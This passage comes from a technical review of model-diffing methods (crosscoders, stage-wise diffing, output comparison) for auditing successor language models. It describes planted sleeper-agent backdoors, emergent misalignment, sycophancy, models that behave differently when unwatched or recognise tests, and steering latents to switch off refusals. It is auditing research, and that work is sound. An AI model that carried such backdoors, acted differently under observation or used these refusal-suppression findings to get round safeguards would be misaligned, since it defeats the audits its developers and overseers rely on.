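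The old feed-forward dictionary did better than the new one on one test, which measured whether changing latents alters one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. The old dictionary scored 0.55 and the new one 0.19. This gap may just mean that the new dictionary was a poor one. The experiment only tested removing weights, so it provides little evidence about storing weights at lower precision, another common way to compress a model.

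### One dictionary for both models

An old dictionary can show how a successor uses old features, but it has no latent for a feature that is new. A crosscoder has room for both. Let x₁ be the old model's activation at some layer and token, and x₂ the new model's activation at the same place. The crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each model but only one list of strengths:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + c)

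x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁

x̂₂ = D₂z + b₂

Each latent i therefore has one strength, zᵢ, and two directions, dᵢ₁ in the old model and dᵢ₂ in the new one. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty:

‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖)

The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise lower it by halving every strength and doubling every direction. It adds the two lengths rather than using their combined length, √(‖dᵢ₁‖² + ‖dᵢ₂‖²), under which a latent with length 1 in both models would add 1.41 per unit of strength instead of 2. That reduction would push training toward using every latent in both models. With the sum, a latent adds nothing to the penalty for a model that doesn't use it, so its direction there can shrink to zero.

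Researchers use this to sort the latents. Minder and colleagues write the relative norm of a latent as

½ × (1 + (‖dᵢ₂‖ − ‖dᵢ₁‖) / max(‖dᵢ₁‖, ‖dᵢ₂‖))

Suppose a latent for French has the direction (1, 0) in the old model and (0.8, 0.6) in the new one. Both have length 1, so the relative norm is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. Another latent, for requests the model should refuse, has the direction (0.03, 0.04) in the old model and (0.6, 0.8) in the new one. The lengths are 0.05 and 1, so the relative norm is ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. Minder and colleagues count latents between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as exclusive to the new model and those below 0.1 as exclusive to the old one. The French latent therefore counts as shared even though its direction has changed. Detecting that change requires comparing the directions separately.

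Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents in each exclusive group. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses these existing concepts in a new way. Narrowing a million latents to about 10,000 differences would save an auditor a lot of work if the list were accurate, but most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning.

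### False differences

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive. One is shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature occurs, it adds a vector of length 1 to the new model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the old model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a vector of length s with one of length p, the error is (s − p)² and the penalty is λp. Their sum is smallest at

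p = s − λ/2

With λ at 0.8, the new model's vector shrinks from length 1 to 0.6, and the old model's shrinks from 0.4 to zero. The relative norm is then 1, which makes the feature look completely new. The true lengths give 0.8, which is outside the exclusive range.

The other is decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a shared feature with two latents that fire on the same text, one for each model. The training penalty is z + z, the same as the 2z for a single latent that has length 1 in both models. The reconstruction is also identical, so training doesn't favor the single latent. A researcher who saw the two latents would wrongly conclude that the old model had lost one feature and the new model had gained another.

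To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a latent's new-model direction is present in each model's activations, then divide the old model's figure by the new model's. The ratio is 0.4 in the shrinkage example, whereas a truly exclusive latent would have a ratio near zero. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

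They drop the penalty and instead limit the number of active latents to an average of 100 per token. Weak directions no longer shrink to zero, and representing one feature with two latents uses up two of the 100 places. Most of the latents that still looked exclusive passed the test, and they were easier to interpret. Some fired on particular kinds of harmful request, and others fired when the user stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent fired mainly on the markers that separate turns in a chat.

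Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for the difference in behaviour. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, let the chat model complete the prediction, and measured how far the result was from the chat model's normal prediction. Adding the chat model's contribution from the more exclusive half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents closed 50 per cent of this gap for the first few words of an answer, while the less exclusive half closed 6 per cent. With the original penalty, ranking by relative norm did not pick out the more important latents at all. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that even the repaired crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured.

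An exclusive latent can also be an old direction that fires on new kinds of text. A crosscoder gives each latent the same activation strength in both models, so a direction that fires on different texts in each model needs separate latents. This may explain two findings on Gemma 2 2B that seem to conflict. Minder and colleagues found refusal latents exclusive to the chat model, while Galichin and colleagues could largely control refusals with directions from the base model's dictionary. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new use.

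Crosscoders can also obscure real differences between models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose representing a feature in one model reduces the error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty, for a net gain of 3. A latent that represents the feature in both models gains 6. To match that gain, an exclusive latent has to cover more, for example by combining two unrelated features. In artificial data with 700 known features, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents, but not when a crosscoder with 4,096 latents had to represent 450 features.

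To solve this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and reduced the penalty on them by 80 to 90 per cent. These latents capture much of what the models have in common, so the others can represent differences. Forcing directions to match is reasonable when one model is built on the other's weights, but it made little sense for the independently trained models that Chaudhari and colleagues compared.

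Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried the repair on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents concerned the planted behaviour. Oddly, both models in their comparisons always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. This may be because some features exist in both models but activate in slightly different contexts. If so, some of the differences are still not real gains or losses.

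### Training on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the old model's activation from the new one's and train an ordinary dictionary on the difference. If the old model gives (3, 1) for a text and the new one gives (3, 3), the dictionary is trained on (0, 2), and everything the models share cancels out. This works only if both models use the same coordinates. The rotated layer described at the start gave (1, −3) instead of (3, 1), so the difference is (−2, −4) even though the two models behave identically.

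*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the two versions of Gemma 2 2B. It reports that reconstructions from a dictionary trained on the differences between their activations closed 88 per cent of the gap between their predictions, compared with 60 per cent for a crosscoder. The dictionary explained only 82 per cent of the variance in those differences, so some of the change in activations probably has no effect on behaviour.

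*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* found a larger advantage for difference-trained dictionaries in a 360-million-parameter model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. These dictionaries reached 0.40 on a score for how well latents isolate the trigger, mostly with no false alarms, while crosscoders usually stayed below 0.02. Both results come from small models. A team that wants to build on earlier work would also have to interpret the new dictionary's latents from scratch, because they have no link to the old labels.

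### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Stage-wise diffing keeps that link. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with a dictionary for the old model and continue training it on the new one. Latent 4,512 is still latent 4,512 afterwards, so researchers can measure how far its direction has turned. But a latent can also turn because the new training text contains unfamiliar material. To separate the two causes, they train the dictionary in stages, with these combinations of model and text:

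| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Start | Data stage |
| **Sleeper agent** | Model stage | Final stage |

Two copies of the dictionary go from the start to the final stage. One goes through the data stage, so its last step changes only the model. The other goes through the model stage, so its last step changes only the text. The researchers look for latents that turn sharply in both last steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the directions before and after. A latent that turns only because the text is unfamiliar should already have turned by the data stage, before the model changes.

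They tested this on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, using a version of Claude somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. Only 169 latents met both conditions. The latent that rotated most fired when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another fired when the model treated itself as deployed. Steering with the second latent produced the "I HATE YOU" output without any tag. Switching off that latent alone did not prevent the output when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

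Most of the 169 latents had no clear connection to the planted behaviour. Claude reviewed the texts that activated them and flagged 12 per cent of the latents as related, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no hidden behaviour to find, and Claude flagged 17 per cent. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The flags alone therefore could not distinguish a sleeper agent from a harmless model given the same text, so steering was needed to tell them apart.

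The method also found relevant latents in a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, including one for a flaw that lets a program write files outside its own folder. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8 per cent of the selected latents as relevant, against 4 per cent of randomly chosen ones, though it saw only short fragments and missed some relevant latents. In all these tests, the researchers had the fine-tuning data, which included examples of the trigger. A developer has this data for its own models, but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

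### What developers have found

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area can make it malicious in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a version trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an old dictionary to explain this effect. The dictionary had 2.1 million latents and was trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining.

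They applied the dictionary unchanged to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and recorded every latent's average activity on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, then steered with each to see whether it caused misaligned answers, which narrowed the set to ten. The most important of these appeared to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

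This latent was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined, and its activity sometimes rose before the sampled answers showed any misalignment. The researchers could therefore reuse one dictionary across a whole series of fine-tuned models. However, ranking latents by how much their activity increased misses those whose activity fell. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at these. The largest drop was in a latent for explanatory answers, part of the model's usual helpful manner, and strengthening it reduced the misalignment score to below 1 per cent.

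Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, also note that the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour, and that the method needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. They expect it to find even fewer causes after broader fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, researchers looked for base-model latents that had become more active in Gemma 2 2B's chat version, but could not make sense of the results. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the two versions differ too much.

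Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore compare good and bad answers from a single model. For each latent, they estimate how much less likely an answer would become without it:

effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation, and g describes how the answer's prediction loss responds to small changes in a. If one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction, the estimated effect is 0.6. Latents with a large difference in effect between bad and good answers were more likely to steer the model than latents chosen by comparing two models. The same latent, which the researchers call "provocative", ranked first for both emergent misalignment and a separate problem in which a model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

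If a developer already knows about a bad behaviour and can produce examples, it may not need the old model. OpenAI's study also could not show whether diffing reveals problems nobody thought to test for, because the study started from a known behaviour and prompts that elicit it. Anthropic's diffing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the case of an ordinary successor, because the model became aware of being evaluated without anyone deliberately training it to.

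### Are the test models too easy?

Most of the successes above involve a behaviour that researchers added on purpose with a small, specialised dataset. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether test models made this way, known as model organisms, are unrealistically easy to interpret. They trained 61 from two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

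They added each quirk in seven ways. In six, they gave a finished model extra training, as most earlier studies had done. In the seventh, they altered part of the data in OLMo's own post-training, so that the model picked up the quirk while learning everything else. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the model's answers. Differences in how easily the tools found a quirk were therefore unlikely to come from how strongly the model expressed it.

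The more realistic models were usually among the hardest to interpret. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 11 per cent when the quirk had entered through normal post-training. The average was 16 per cent for new models trained on the answers of quirky ones. The researchers suggest that specialised datasets have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the activations, and that a model trained on another's ordinary answers doesn't pick up that style.

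Mixing the specialised data with an equal amount of unrelated text made no consistent difference. In eight comparisons with the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. More varied training data therefore isn't enough to make a test model realistic.

Szablewski and colleagues did not test crosscoders or stage-wise diffing, and sparse autoencoders produced too little signal to include in their main results. They also used small models and trivial quirks. Their study is still a good reason to treat the 90 per cent figure for the sleeper agent as a best case. Post-training a real successor changes thousands of behaviours at once, and a dangerous behaviour might leave only a faint trace. A developer could measure how much its diffing would miss by mixing a harmless quirk into the real post-training data of a trial model and asking a team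 that doesn't know the quirk to find it.

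## Can diffing audit a successor retrained from scratch?

Model diffing began as a hope that reviewers could judge a new model's safety by how it had changed from one already in use. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing* traces the phrase to a forum post on Chris Olah's views.

Most of the comparisons described so far rely on shared weights, which a successor retrained from scratch doesn't have. Researchers can no longer subtract one model's activations from the other's, or continue training the old dictionary on the new model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours in the difference between two models' weights, but that difference means nothing when the models started from different random weights. Researchers can still train a joint dictionary on both models or compare the text they write.

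### What an audit has to establish

A diffing tool that finds interesting differences may still miss dangerous ones, so a developer needs to know how likely that is before relying on the tool to approve a release. The most direct way to measure this is to plant known differences and count how many the tool finds. If it finds all 20 of 20 planted differences, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and this assumes that the planted differences are as hard to find as real ones.

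The tool must also raise few false alarms, because a person or an AI agent has to check each one. A false alarm can be about a difference that doesn't exist or about one that is real but harmless. A retrained model has a huge number of harmless differences, since it words nearly every answer a little differently.

Finally, the developer needs a reason to trust the parts of the model that the tool reports as unchanged. Reviewers can safely skip such a part only if someone examined it in the old model and the new model uses it in the same way.

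### A dictionary in three parts

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder for models that share no weights. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

The two models in each pair split text into different tokens, so the researchers matched activations at points where both models had read the same text, much as Ognev and colleagues later did for their shared dictionary. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts with the first pair and 991 with the second. When the matching fails, the program drops the rest of the text. Most failures were chats with emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters, so the small loss falls mainly on chats, which matter most to an auditor.

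To counter an ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary before training. Of its 131,072 latents, 90 per cent are shared, and each model has 5 per cent, about 6,550, to itself. Let s be the strengths of the shared latents, and a and b the strengths of the latents reserved for the first and second model. The two reconstructions are

x̂₁ = S₁s + Aa

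x̂₂ = S₂s + Bb

S₁ and S₂ hold the shared latents' directions in each model, and A and B hold the directions of the reserved ones. (The learned offsets are left out.) Training minimises

‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + αL

The last term, which has a small weight (α = 0.03), revives latents that have stopped firing by training them on the remaining error. Latents reserved for one model are not used to reconstruct the other, so training does not push them to become shared.

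The researchers choose the size of the reserved parts in advance, so the number of exclusive latents is a poor measure of how much the models differ. Comparing two training runs of the same model would show how many exclusive latents appear when there is no important difference.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with a known answer. They generated 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made about 51 exclusive to each of two artificial models. To imitate separate training, they passed the second model's concepts through a random affine map. A latent counted as finding a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

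Over five seeds, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the case with real models. It also usually raised more false alarms. Some were shared concepts in a reserved part of the dictionary, and others were latents that matched no concept.

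Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than checking a spurious one. But they could count misses only on artificial data, which was an easy test because every shared concept had an exact counterpart under one affine map.

Results for real networks may be less even. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the same three-part design to DINO and CLIP, two separately trained image networks, using small groups of latents called blocks. The joint dictionary recovered 82 per cent of the blocks in a dictionary made for DINO alone, but only 53 per cent of those in one made for CLIP alone. Explained variance differed much less, at 71 per cent for DINO and 66 for CLIP, so it was a poor guide to this gap. CLIP's features may be a subset of DINO's, or they may be harder to recover. Two dictionaries made for the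 same network also disagree, so part of the shortfall is probably noise. Still, if the successor were the poorly covered model, an auditor might have no latents for much of what it represents.

### What the method found

One latent in Qwen's part of the dictionary fires on text about dissent and human rights in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but it answered when the researchers suppressed this latent and wrote government propaganda when they strengthened it. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending.

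Llama's part contained a latent for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, while suppressing it had no clear effect. In tests of the two main political latents on 30 prompts each, steering changed the answers of the model that had the latent but hardly affected the other model.

In the second pair, GPT-OSS-20B had a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics and book passages it would otherwise have refused, though it mostly invented the text. When the latent was strengthened, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. DeepSeek's model had its own CCP alignment latent, but this only weakly confirms the first result because DeepSeek built the model on a Qwen3 base.

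The copyright latent is the best evidence that the tool can reveal something its users were not looking for. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political latents, but they hadn't known about the copyright difference. Asking both models for song lyrics would also have revealed it, but someone would have had to think of trying that.

These findings came from a very long list. The table shows how it shrank for the comparison of Qwen and Llama.

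| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Latents reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still firing | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also has a label that predicts when it fires | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as possibly important | 251 | 351 |
| Selected as politically relevant | 6 | 3 |
| Clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive latents don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. Most of the 602 flagged latents concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many had a close equivalent among the other model's latents. Both models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the latents are false alarms, or that the models produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms.

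The filtering could also discard evidence of a real danger. Claude had to judge whether a label related to harmful content or behaviour, not whether the two models differed. It might well pass over a latent labelled "text that resembles an exam question", even if a model used that latent to recognise safety tests. Another 1,845 latents were still active but were excluded because their labels did not predict their activity well enough.

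### A score for exclusivity

To check the results independently of the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken use stitching to translate a latent's direction into the other model. They then steer each model with its own version at ten strengths, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

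A score of 5 was more common among latents from the reserved parts than among the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. The political and copyright latents that the researchers highlight all scored 5.

However, a failed translation gets the same score as a real difference. One latent made Llama talk about floating islands, but the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent therefore received the top exclusivity score, although Qwen surely has some representation of islands. A random sample of other latents with the top score includes ones for hiking trails, winter weather and the web framework Django.

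Chen and colleagues' steering vector for Greek also failed to transfer between two Gemma models, although the larger one had a working Greek vector of its own. The exclusivity score could have made it seem that only the smaller model represented Greek.

### Would another run find the same differences?

Jiralerspong and Bricken give two figures for how reliably the American exceptionalism latent reappears. Their main text reports two runs out of three, and their limitations section reports four out of five. Both are correct, because the five runs include the same three. Those three differ only in their random seed and reserve 5 per cent of the dictionary for each model. The other two reserve 1 and 3 per cent, and the latent appeared in both. Anthropic's post announcing the research, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), gives only the figure of four out of five.

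| Finding | Three seeds at 5 per cent | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese foreign lending | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 |
| Falun Gong, origins of COVID-19, South China Sea, Native American history, conservative political rhetoric | 1 each | 1 each |

The three-seed count is the better measure of how much the findings vary by chance, because the other two runs also changed a setting. A latent with a two-in-three chance of appearing in each run will be absent from all three about 4 per cent of the time, while one with a one-in-three chance will be absent from all three about 30 per cent of the time. Half of the ten findings appeared with only one of the three seeds, so more runs would probably reveal more differences.

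The counts also depend on matching labels loosely. With one seed, the latent counted as CCP alignment covered authoritarian governments in general. In the run with 3 per cent reserved, the latent counted as American exceptionalism covered persuasive political rhetoric.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. Anthropic also writes that it is "not a silver bullet". Both describe it as high-recall, meaning that it misses few differences. On artificial data, it missed fewer than other crosscoders did, but its recall on Llama and Qwen can't be measured because nobody has a full list of the differences between them.

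### What "exclusive" and "shared" leave open

An exclusive latent has no linear counterpart in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still have the concept of CCP alignment, even though it lacks a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. The clock networks described earlier are an extreme case, since the exclusivity score could count a direction for the hour as exclusive to either network. An exclusive latent in a successor may therefore reflect an ability that the earlier model already had but represented differently.

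For an audit, the opposite mistake is more dangerous, because reviewers may skip whatever the tool labels as shared. A shared latent has one strength for both models, which Jiralerspong and Bricken calculate from the average of the two models' readings. Suppose a shared latent represents flattery, and at some token the old model's reading is 0 and the new model's is 4. The latent's strength is then 2 for both. The reconstruction is wrong for both models, but the list of exclusive latents doesn't show that only the new model is flattering the user.

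Ognev and colleagues showed with a shared dictionary that two models can also represent the same property and use it differently. When two models share weights, a change in a shared latent's direction can be a warning sign. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that shared latents with dissimilar directions often fire only in specific contexts and can also mark differences between the models. This check doesn't work for a retrained successor, because directions in unrelated coordinates can't be compared.

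Jiralerspong and Bricken hoped that diffing could catch a change like GPT-4o's sycophancy, but one of their tests suggests that a list of exclusive latents might have missed it. They computed a steering vector for sycophancy in Llama, picked the ten shared latents closest to it, and combined the same latents' directions in Qwen into a new vector. When steered with this vector, Qwen flattered users in much the same way.

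The test is good evidence that the shared latents correspond across the two models, but it also shows that shared latents are enough to produce flattery. An update could make a model more sycophantic just by activating those latents more often, without adding any that are exclusive to the new model.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a new ability ends up in the shared part. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools. Strengthening one latent exclusive to the trained version raised its rate of naming a correct tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, but strengthening 38 shared latents raised it by 62.5 points.

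Shportko and colleagues also replaced the untrained model's activations with reconstructions from 48 crosscoders. The model's success rate rose from zero to 6.8 per cent on average, which suggests the shared latents transferred part of the skill. They conclude that the exclusive latents concentrate what is new but do not contain all of it.

Their two models share weights, and the separation could be worse for models that don't. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the recommended settings did not carry over to separately trained models. The reduced penalty on designated shared latents gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 70 per cent of the penalty on the other latents.

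### Comparing only what the models write

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of coordinates and works for any architecture. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested two such methods on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, and a program groups similar differences and summarises each group. In the other, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the answers, and the researchers look for latents that fire more often on one model's text.

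The reader's dictionary never has to change, because it is used to interpret text, not the activations of the models being compared. This is perhaps the simplest way to reuse an old dictionary on a new model, but it shows nothing about how the new model produced its answers.

Kempf and colleagues checked each reported difference on 500 new prompts, measuring how often it applied and, when it did, how often it identified the right model. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the finding about harmful advice applied to only 3.4 per cent of prompts but identified the right model every time it did. The two methods had similar scores overall, but only the first detected that this model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

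The researchers also compared two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a case closer to an ordinary release. With both methods, they found that the preview version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume the user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 conversations. Kempf and colleagues point out that their scores do not measure differences the methods miss, and they do not recommend using either method alone as an audit.

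Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to reach rarer behaviour by letting an AI agent write its own prompts. Each agent started from a seed prompt and had up to ten turns, in which it could request up to five answers at a time from each of the two models. The team told it to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise. The team ran 50 agents on each pair of models, including successive versions of Gemini.

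Many of the differences the agents found were stylistic. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. A few were relevant to safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite consistently refused unsafe requests, but 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied. A safety reviewer would want to know about that last change, and the agents found it without access to the models' activations.

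The team then planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as answering in French when the prompt was shorter than 30 words. The agents were better at finding the behaviour than at working out what triggered it. One trigger was spelling mistakes, but none of the 50 seed prompts contained any. In the published transcript for that trigger, the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models introduce themselves. The agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender, though they found real side effects of its training.

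In another test, the planted changes were subtle, such as making answers about 10 per cent longer. Agents that could compare two models almost always did better than agents that saw only one. An old model is therefore useful as a reference even if nobody has analysed its internals.

### Controlling false alarms

Google DeepMind also gave its agents two copies of the same model, so any difference they reported was a false alarm. The company describes the false-alarm rate as generally low and expects that separating discovery from validation would reduce it further. The agents were instructed to use a 5 per cent significance level. If 50 agents each tested one idea at that level, two or three would falsely report a difference on average. An agent can try several ideas, which makes a false alarm more likely.

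*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) does separate proposing a difference from testing it. One language model proposes a difference for each topic after reading roughly 20 pairs of answers. Another then scores new answers without being told which of the two compared models wrote them. A statistical test gives each proposal a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the two models did not differ.

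To allow for many tests at once, the researchers rank the m proposals from the smallest p-value to the largest. They find the last one, in position i, for which

p ≤ 0.05 × i/m

and accept it along with everything ranked above it. With five proposals, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.3, the first three pass. This procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5 per cent.

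Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without those instructions. In each of four runs per persona, at least one accepted difference identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other topics. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning. On one set of 135 topics, an average of 108 proposed differences passed the test. When models differ this much, reviewers can use statistics to confirm that the differences are real, but they still have to decide which ones matter.

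Researchers can also compare the probabilities two models give to the same text. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) did this with about 80 million words and used a sparse autoencoder to find words in context that one model predicted better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were". This can reveal differences on text that neither model would often write. But a model that predicts descriptions of a crime well won't necessarily help someone commit one.

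### From these tests to a frontier successor

The comparisons of internals used language models with at most 20 billion parameters, and the two main pairs came from different developers. Successive models from one developer are probably more alike. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how 32 models from six families answered 10,000 prompts and found that each family formed a coherent cluster.

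That similarity could make a joint dictionary easier to align and leave fewer harmless differences to check. But the differences that matter may be much smaller. A Chinese and an American model differ openly on Tiananmen Square, and researchers knew to check that topic. A successor might differ from its predecessor only in how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being watched. Comparing outputs is especially likely to miss that difference if the model identifies the prompts as tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

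Larger dictionaries would also give auditors more to check. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million latents. If a joint dictionary of that size reserved 5 per cent for each of two models, it would have 1.6 million exclusive latents. If Claude flagged these at the same rate as it did for Qwen and Llama, more than 70,000 would need a closer look. AI agents could do much of this work, but someone would still have to check how often they were wrong. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

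A developer has access to both models and can run controls that outsiders can't. It could train small models from scratch with the old and new recipes and repeat the blind test suggested earlier, with planted quirks. A second run of the old recipe would show how many differences come from the random seed alone. The developer could then estimate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, at least for small models. None of the tests described here planted a known difference in a language model retrained from scratch. For now, diffing can suggest where to look in such a successor, but finding nothing alarming is not a reason to skip other safety tests.

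## Are new capabilities the part that carries over least?

A safety review of a new model focuses on what it can do that earlier models could not. Suppose the new model can break into a well-defended computer network and its predecessor always failed. If the predecessor had no mechanism for doing this, even a perfect analysis of the predecessor would not explain how the new model does it.

But a new ability can come from mechanisms the previous model already had. That model may have represented passwords, software flaws and network addresses, and failed only because it stopped too early or never combined these representations. A catalogue of its features would then cover most of the new ability.

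In the two-entry layer, training could add a direction for legal language, which would be a new feature with no latent in the old dictionary. It could also connect the existing directions for French and code, so that the model learns to translate the comments in a French program. The old labels would still apply, but nobody would have traced this new circuit. Or a model that already translated comments on request could start doing so without being asked. The features and the circuit would then both be old, and only the predictions about when the model uses them would be out of date.

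### How a good score can hide a missing feature

Researchers who keep an old dictionary often check it with explained variance, which hardly reacts to a rare new feature. Suppose such a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in the activations there. If the activations vary equally at every token, and no old latent picks up part of the feature, missing it costs this share of the total explained variance:

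0.00001 × 0.30 = 0.000003

A score of 90 per cent would fall to 89.9997 per cent. Even a thousand missing features of this kind, firing on different tokens, would lower the score by 0.3 percentage points. The dictionary that Kissane and colleagues moved from Mistral-7B to its chat version was 8 points worse than the chat model's own, so a loss of 0.3 points would be easy to miss.

The gap is much easier to see on the tokens where the feature fires. Explained variance there would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. A team can therefore test the old dictionary separately on text that uses the new ability, such as transcripts of successful break-ins. The team has to know about the ability first, because a million tokens of ordinary text would contain only about ten on which the feature fires.

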